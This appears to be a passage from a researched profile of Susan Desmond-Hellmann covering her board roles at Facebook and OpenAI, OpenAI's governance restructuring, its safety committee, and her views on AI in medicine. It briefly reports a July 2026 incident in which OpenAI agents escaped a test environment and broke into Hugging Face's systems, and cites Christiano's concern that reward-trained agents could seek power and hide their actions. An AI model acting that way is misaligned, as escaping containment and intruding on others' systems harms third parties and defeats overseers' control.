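Desmond-Hellmann left Facebook's board on October 30, 2019. In a letter published by Facebook (2019), she said that growing demands from her job as a chief executive, her extended family and her own health left her too little time for the board. She added that she remained positive about the company and that its shareholders needed a "fully engaged" board.

The Wall Street Journal gave another account of her departure in an April 2020 article, republished by Fox Business as *Zuckerberg asserts power at Facebook*. One unnamed person said Desmond-Hellmann had told some people that she left partly because the board was not operating properly and management was not considering its feedback. She disputed this and told the newspaper that Facebook's press release was accurate. Zuckerberg declined to comment, and a company spokesman denied some of the article's other claims.

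The same article partly supports the unnamed person's story. It reports that two other independent directors, Kenneth Chenault and Jeffrey Zients, led a group that began meeting separately in 2019 because they feared that management was dismissing their views. Chenault had earlier proposed that an outside group study Facebook's problems and report directly to the board, bypassing Zuckerberg, but other directors opposed the idea. Another director, Erskine Bowles, complained after leaving that Facebook's leaders had ignored his advice on politics. These accounts also come from unnamed people, and the article does not say that Desmond-Hellmann joined the separate meetings.

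Her official reasons are also credible, because she soon gave up her main job on the same grounds. She joined the board of the drug company Pfizer in April 2020, but by then she was no longer running a foundation. Both explanations could be true, since the unnamed person said her dissatisfaction was only part of the reason. Whether it played any part depends on whether one believes that person or her.

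After Desmond-Hellmann left, Facebook had no lead independent director for more than four months. In March it appointed Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, in an announcement that quoted Zuckerberg calling the role "important" (Facebook, 2020). Her departure also prompted the board to make a modest reform by giving one of its committees the job of finding and nominating directors. The committee's members were to be Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, venture capitalists who had each been on the board for more than a decade.

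### Other boards, and the Altria shares

Before joining Facebook's board, she was a director of Affymetrix, which made chips for reading genes, from 2004 to 2009, while she worked at Genentech. She joined the board of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, while running UCSF, and has since left that board. She was also a director of Pfizer, whose business is much closer to her own expertise, and she still held that position when she joined OpenAI.

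Her best-known conflict of interest came from her investments. In June 2010, less than a year after she became chancellor of UCSF, The New York Times asked about her shares in Altria, which owns the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA. UCSF treats people with lung cancer, and its researchers are among the tobacco industry's most persistent critics. She sold the shares the next day and later gave $134,000 to the university's tobacco control centre. She said that her stockbroker had bought many of her holdings and she was too busy to oversee them all.

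She had listed the shares on her financial disclosure statement, but the disclosure had no effect until a reporter asked about it. Her explanation is plausible for someone with a large portfolio, but she could have avoided the problem by telling her broker not to buy tobacco stocks. The sale and the donation quickly resolved the problem, and nobody has shown that the shares affected any decision she made as chancellor.

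### OpenAI rebuilds its board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation. That November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. He was joined by the software executive Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers.

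Unlike Zuckerberg, Altman had no founder's votes to protect him. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and did, but they could not uphold the decision without the staff's support. An independent board may therefore need to persuade employees and investors as well as win a vote.

Desmond-Hellmann joined OpenAI's board on March 8, 2024, with Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat the same day. OpenAI (2024) called the appointments a first step towards a larger board. It said it had chosen the three women for their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation, including backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance. Desmond-Hellmann had gained such experience at Genentech and the Gates Foundation. She was not an AI specialist,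 and OpenAI did not present her as one. She had no part in dismissing Altman or reinstating him as chief executive.

### A charity that controls a company

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That purpose is the same as the Foundation's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

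The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, insisted on these terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, under which the charity would have lost control. Its main concern is that the same people run the Foundation and the company. At the time, all but one of the Foundation's directors sat on both boards.

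A director who sits on both the Foundation's board and the company's board owes different duties on each. The Foundation's directors must serve its mission and the public, while the company's directors must also consider its investors, except on safety matters. If the company's board favoured a profitable plan that harmed the mission, the Foundation could respond by replacing that board, but directors who sit on both would have to overrule their own decision and perhaps dismiss themselves. *Not For Private Gain* argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over it is "effectively meaningless".

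Desmond-Hellmann sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The Foundation has had eleven directors since September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined. Nine of them also sit on the company's board. Christiano and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, are not on the company's board but may observe its meetings. These two would need at least four of the other nine to join them to form a majority before the Foundation could act against the company's board.

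The overlap also means that the company's directors largely choose themselves, because the nine of them form a majority of the Foundation board that appoints them. At Facebook, Zuckerberg likewise controlled the board that was supposed to oversee him. OpenAI's other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares after the restructuring, so if it opposed a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to favor removal.

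OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* defends the arrangement as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and argues that giving both organisations one mission lets the company's mission and commercial success advance together. As safeguards, the agreements with the attorneys general require directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties. They also gave the Foundation a year to find a second director without a seat on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about a month before the deadline.

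Shared directors have one practical advantage, which is that they know what the company is planning. But Kolter and Christiano learn much of the same by observing the company's board meetings, without taking on a second set of duties. The critics therefore have a strong case, although it shows a weakness in the structure rather than misconduct by any director.

The Foundation itself has a conflict of interest that separate boards would not resolve. Its wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, and it will receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

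### Who can stop a release

The Foundation's most specific power over the company lies with its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews models and can require fixes or delay a release. The committee can stop a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk standards.

Desmond-Hellmann does not appear on any list of the committee's members that OpenAI has published. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, two months after she joined the board, the directors on it were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined in June. She was also missing from the list when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment later that year. In June 2026, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) named Kolter as chair and D'Angelo and Nakasone as members, but its entry on her did not mention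 the committee. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Christiano to the committee.

She may well sit on other committees. The company must have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that these committees exist or of who sits on them.

Kolter testified in court that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. However, the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that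 ensures safety.

The arrangement faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own. Staff had seen warning signs since May, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

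Desmond-Hellmann is not on the committee, so she does not vote on its release decisions, but she still has responsibilities for safety. As a Foundation director she can ask whether the committee has the staff and information it needs, and as a company director she must put the mission first whenever a safety question reaches the full board.

### Her position in late 2026

On July 21, the day of the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI added two bankers to both boards: David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the choice as preparation for selling shares to the public. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

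Not For Private Gain lists six of the company's nine directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. Only Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Nakasone are not on the list. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent but let that board decide which outside interests compromise a director's judgement. Under a strict standard, OpenAI might not have an independent majority, and Desmond-Hellmann would be among the few directors who qualified.

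Her own outside roles deserve the same scrutiny. An undated UCSF biography lists her as a director of Pfizer, OpenAI and the drug manufacturer National Resilience, and as an adviser to GV and two financial firms, Lazard and BDT-MSD. GV is the venture capital arm of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google competes directly with OpenAI. The biography must date from March 2024 or later because it mentions OpenAI, so she has probably advised GV while serving on OpenAI's board, though she may have left GV since.

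Advising GV is a much weaker tie than working for Google, and her work there may be limited to health companies. It could still matter if GV considered investing in a rival of OpenAI, or if she learned that OpenAI was planning a product that would compete with one of GV's companies. Her role at Pfizer could create a different conflict, because the Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, and some of the research it funds could help or compete with a drug company.

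A director whose other interests are affected by a matter usually recuses herself, which means she leaves the room and does not vote on it. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell when Desmond-Hellmann would have to do this. The Foundation was clearer when Christiano was appointed. It announced that in his other job, advising the US government on AI standards, he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

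A stock market listing should make some of this public. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Before selling shares, it must publish a prospectus that identifies its independent directors and any large shareholdings they have. The prospectus would not necessarily include an advisory role like the one at GV.

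A stock market listing would also add thousands of shareholders with a financial interest in faster releases. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to choose directors and the safety committee's right to stop a model will remain after a listing.

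## Her public statements on AI, health and risk

Most of what outsiders know about Desmond-Hellmann's own views on AI comes from the last twelve minutes of a two-hour podcast about her career, when she discussed what AI could do for medicine. As one of 28 presidential advisers, she also approved a US government report on AI in research. Others have drawn conclusions about her from her work in medicine.

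### Faster drug development

Peter Attia published an interview with her in April 2025, just over a year after she joined OpenAI's board. Her biography on the interview's page at Peter Attia MD includes the board seat, but the page's outline of the conversation lists neither OpenAI nor the risks of AI.

She told The Drive that AI could speed up the laboratory work before human trials and shorten the trials themselves. If a drug takes six years to get from the start of human testing to approval, she suggested aiming to cut that to four. Much of the saving would come from having software draft the reports that trial staff spend a great deal of time compiling. The schedule would then depend on the patients, without being held up by report writing.

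How much time AI could save depends on the stage of drug development. Before human trials, researchers choose a molecule and test it in cells and animals. AI can rank or design candidates, so chemists need to make fewer of them. Next, a phase one trial looks for a safe dose in a small group, a phase two trial works out the schedule and which patients to treat, and a large phase three trial tests whether the drug works. AI can help plan these trials and write them up, but it cannot speed up the results in patients. In the colon cancer trial of Avastin, half the patients on the placebo were still alive after 15 months, so researchers had to wait well over a year to learn whether the drug lengthened life.

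Her two-year saving is therefore plausible for some drugs and impossible for others. If treating and following patients takes three of the six years, AI could shorten the other three years of work. If it takes four and a half, AI could save at most a year and a half.

The main problem is the failure rate of drug candidates, not speed. According to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), an announcement of grants by the OpenAI Foundation, 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. At that rate, a company has to put an average of ten candidates into trials for each one that succeeds, however quickly it writes its reports. Raising the success rate to 20 percent would cut that number to five.

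Mahajan and Trefethen blame many of the failures on the difficulty of predicting how the body will absorb a drug and where the drug will go. They think AI could learn to predict this, but only with better data than researchers now have. Their emphasis on AI's limits is somewhat more credible because they work for an organisation that Desmond-Hellmann helps to govern and that has strong reasons to be optimistic about AI. Even if these predictions were perfect, a drug could reach its target and still fail because the target matters less to the disease than researchers believed.

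### Biomarkers and safety

Desmond-Hellmann and Attia also discussed finding biomarkers as useful as HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Doctors can use it to see whether treatment is working long before the patient's health changes. With a comparable measure for each subtype of a disease, researchers could run small trials in the patients most likely to benefit. AI might find such measures by searching genes, scans and medical records for patterns that people miss.

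Limiting a trial to the patients a drug is likely to help could save more time than faster paperwork. If a drug helps only a quarter of patients, as with Herceptin, a trial limited to them needs a sixteenth as many participants. Doctors have to test four patients to find each one who qualifies, so they screen a quarter as many people as an unselected trial would enrol. If patients arrive at a steady rate, recruitment takes six months instead of two years.

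But the biomarker has to exist, and Genentech never found one for Avastin. An early measure of a drug's effect can also mislead, as delayed progression did with Avastin in breast cancer.

She also proposed using AI to monitor a drug's safety in every patient who takes it. Trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If 400 people receive a drug that harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 67 percent chance that none of them is harmed. Among 100,000 patients in ordinary care, about 100 would be harmed, and software that analyzes their medical records might detect the harm.

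It is hard to tell what caused the harm, because doctors in ordinary care don't assign drugs at random, and the patients who take a drug may have been sicker to begin with. This monitoring also mostly starts after approval, so it would bring approval forward only if regulators accepted less safety evidence beforehand. That would shift some of the risk to the first patients.

She was less hopeful about liquid biopsies, blood tests that look for DNA shed by tumours, because she thought they were not sensitive enough to find cancer early. AI can only partly solve this problem. If a small tumour sheds so little DNA that a blood sample contains one fragment on average, about 37 percent of samples will contain none, and AI would have to look for some other sign of cancer in them.

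### Private records and access to care

Attia later listed the potential of training AI models on private clinical data among his lessons from the interview, according to Peter Attia MD. This is his summary, so it can't be taken as her proposal. The idea fits her earlier work, since the knowledge network she helped propose in 2011 also depended on linking patients' records. Hospital records show how patients fared after treatment, which a model cannot learn from textbooks.

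Researchers can also apply an existing model to private records without training it on them. At Boston Children's Hospital, they used AI to reanalyse difficult cases of rare disease in children, and experts reviewed the leads it produced. OpenAI Forum's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* cites a paper on this work in The New England Journal of Medicine. The paper's title reports that such reanalysis produces more diagnoses. This supports the idea that hospital records contain answers doctors have missed. It doesn't settle whether companies should train models on those records, which would raise harder questions of consent and privacy. OpenAI would gain commercially from access to such records, so any director who argued for it would have a conflict of interest to declare.

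The programme's description also lists AI and "global access to care" among its topics, but Desmond-Hellmann spoke mostly about the people who provide care. She thought AI could reduce burnout by reconciling patients' charts, connecting scattered information and making it easier for patients to move between parts of the health system. Understaffed clinics would benefit if this gave staff more time for patients, but a tool that needs reliable electronic records will be least useful to clinics with poor ones.

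OpenAI, where Desmond-Hellmann is a director, and the Gates Foundation, which she used to lead, are working together on access to care through Horizon 1000. The OpenAI Forum describes the project as a pilot to strengthen primary care for African clinics and their communities. There is no public evidence that she had a part in it. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, says in his Foresight Institute profile that more than 230 million people use AI for health each week. That figure does not show how many of them got good advice or could not have seen a doctor.

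### The PCAST report

In September 2021 Desmond-Hellmann joined PCAST, the president's council of science advisers from universities, companies and government. In October 2023 President Joe Biden asked the council how AI could help research on major social and global problems. The council answered in *Supercharging Research* (2024).

They made five recommendations:

- Give academic researchers, government laboratories, nonprofits and smaller companies access to shared models, data and computing power, starting with full funding for the National AI Research Resource, then a pilot project.
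- Let approved researchers use more federal data, with privacy protections.
- Fund AI research that joins universities, companies and government laboratories.
- Ask scientists who apply for federal grants to explain how they will use AI responsibly, and fund research on measuring accuracy, fairness and reliability.
- Experiment with ways for scientists and AI to work together, aiming for good science instead of as much automation as possible.

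The risks PCAST listed were wrong or biased results, faulty science, threats to privacy and intellectual property, heavy energy use and malicious use. Its main remedies were expert human supervision, testing, and existing guidelines such as the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It did not list loss of human control over advanced AI. This is weak evidence about what the members thought of that danger, because Biden had asked them about research and had assigned subjects such as national security and jobs to other bodies.

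Desmond-Hellmann's personal contribution to the report is undocumented. She was not in the ten-member working group that prepared it, which was led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene. The full council then reviewed and approved the report. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list her as present on April 23, 2024, and record a unanimous vote but no remark from her. This is enough to say that she endorsed the report, but not to attribute any particular sentence to her.

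She had joined OpenAI's board six weeks before the vote, but the report identifies her only as the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation. The omission matters a little, because Greene told the meeting that open models would keep researchers from depending on a few private companies, and she could have meant OpenAI among them. But the advice was general, and executives from Microsoft, Google Cloud and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD sat openly in the working group.

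### The OpenAI Foundation's health grants

Desmond-Hellmann is a director of OpenAI, whose charity, the OpenAI Foundation, funds medical research through its life sciences programme. This is one of two programmes that share the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. It began in April 2026 with AI for Alzheimer's. The Foundation believes AI can help scientists develop better treatments for the disease.

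In September the Foundation added Public Data for Health, with more than $125 million in initial grants for data that researchers anywhere can use. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some valuable datasets never appear because no single institution has enough reason to fund them. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will collect data on how drugs move through the body and run blind competitions to see whose models predict it best. Another will help CTD Commons try to acquire the files of abandoned drugs, including animal tests, manufacturing details and correspondence with the FDA. Companies never publish most of this material. The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of hundreds of tumours, so that designers of personal cancer vaccines no longer have to infer them from DNA.

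All this is close to Desmond-Hellmann's experience. She spent years guiding drugs through trials, and the data the Foundation wants, which follow biology across several steps, resemble the linked layers of the 2011 knowledge network. Inside Philanthropy writes in its guide to the Foundation, produced with some help from AI, that her philanthropic record "maps onto" the Foundation's interests in life sciences and curing disease.

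The resemblance does not show that she designed the programme. Jacob Trefethen runs it, and he previously directed more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. An AI company's charity would probably have chosen medical research without her, since medical advances are among the most popular promises made for AI. As a director she shares responsibility for the Foundation's spending, and she may well have advised on these grants, but neither she nor the Foundation has publicly described such a role.

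### What she has said about AI risk

Desmond-Hellmann has made no known public statement about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), loss of control, or how fast companies should develop AI. She also hasn't set out her own position on regulation. The closest she has come is voting for PCAST's report, which supported using regulatory frameworks as part of a culture of responsible AI use in science.

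When OpenAI announced its new directors in March 2024, members of an online AI safety forum asked what anyone knew about the directors' views on AI, and found almost nothing. One commenter guessed that OpenAI had looked for people who were very recognisably the type to sit on boards, and doubted that such people would have technical knowledge. Another thought they sounded competent and charitable, but could not tell from their biographies whether they were cautious. Only a handful of people reading a press release had looked, so their failure to find anything proved little at the time. It means more now, because the main addition to Desmond-Hellmann's public statements on AI in the two and a half years since has been an interview about medicine.

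An ordinary explanation for her silence is that directors customarily speak through the company or its chair, as Bret Taylor did when he signed *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), an account of the Foundation's plans. Directors also learn confidential information, and executives may tell a director less if she airs disagreements. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, a period in which lawyers discourage careless remarks. Even Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had made no public comment on the recent security incidents by September 2026. Her silence is therefore equally compatible with deep concern that she expresses in private and very little interest in the subject.

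But not every director follows this custom. When Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board that month, he wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano feared that because companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, the agents could undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. Even readers who think him too pessimistic can compare his stated views with how the board behaves.

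They cannot make that comparison with Desmond-Hellmann. OpenAI's directors have a mission to benefit all of humanity, but the public does not elect them and has few ways to hold them to account beyond judging what they say and do. Her own advice on public health also favors speaking out. Speaking to Attia about false medical claims on social media, she said that "nature abhors a vacuum" and argued that people who know the facts should state them, because their silence lets others fill the space.

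Desmond-Hellmann has good reason to be discreet about particular models, board votes and investigations, but much less reason to be discreet about her general views. She could say how likely she thinks a loss of control over AI is, or what evidence would persuade her to support delaying a release, without revealing anything confidential.
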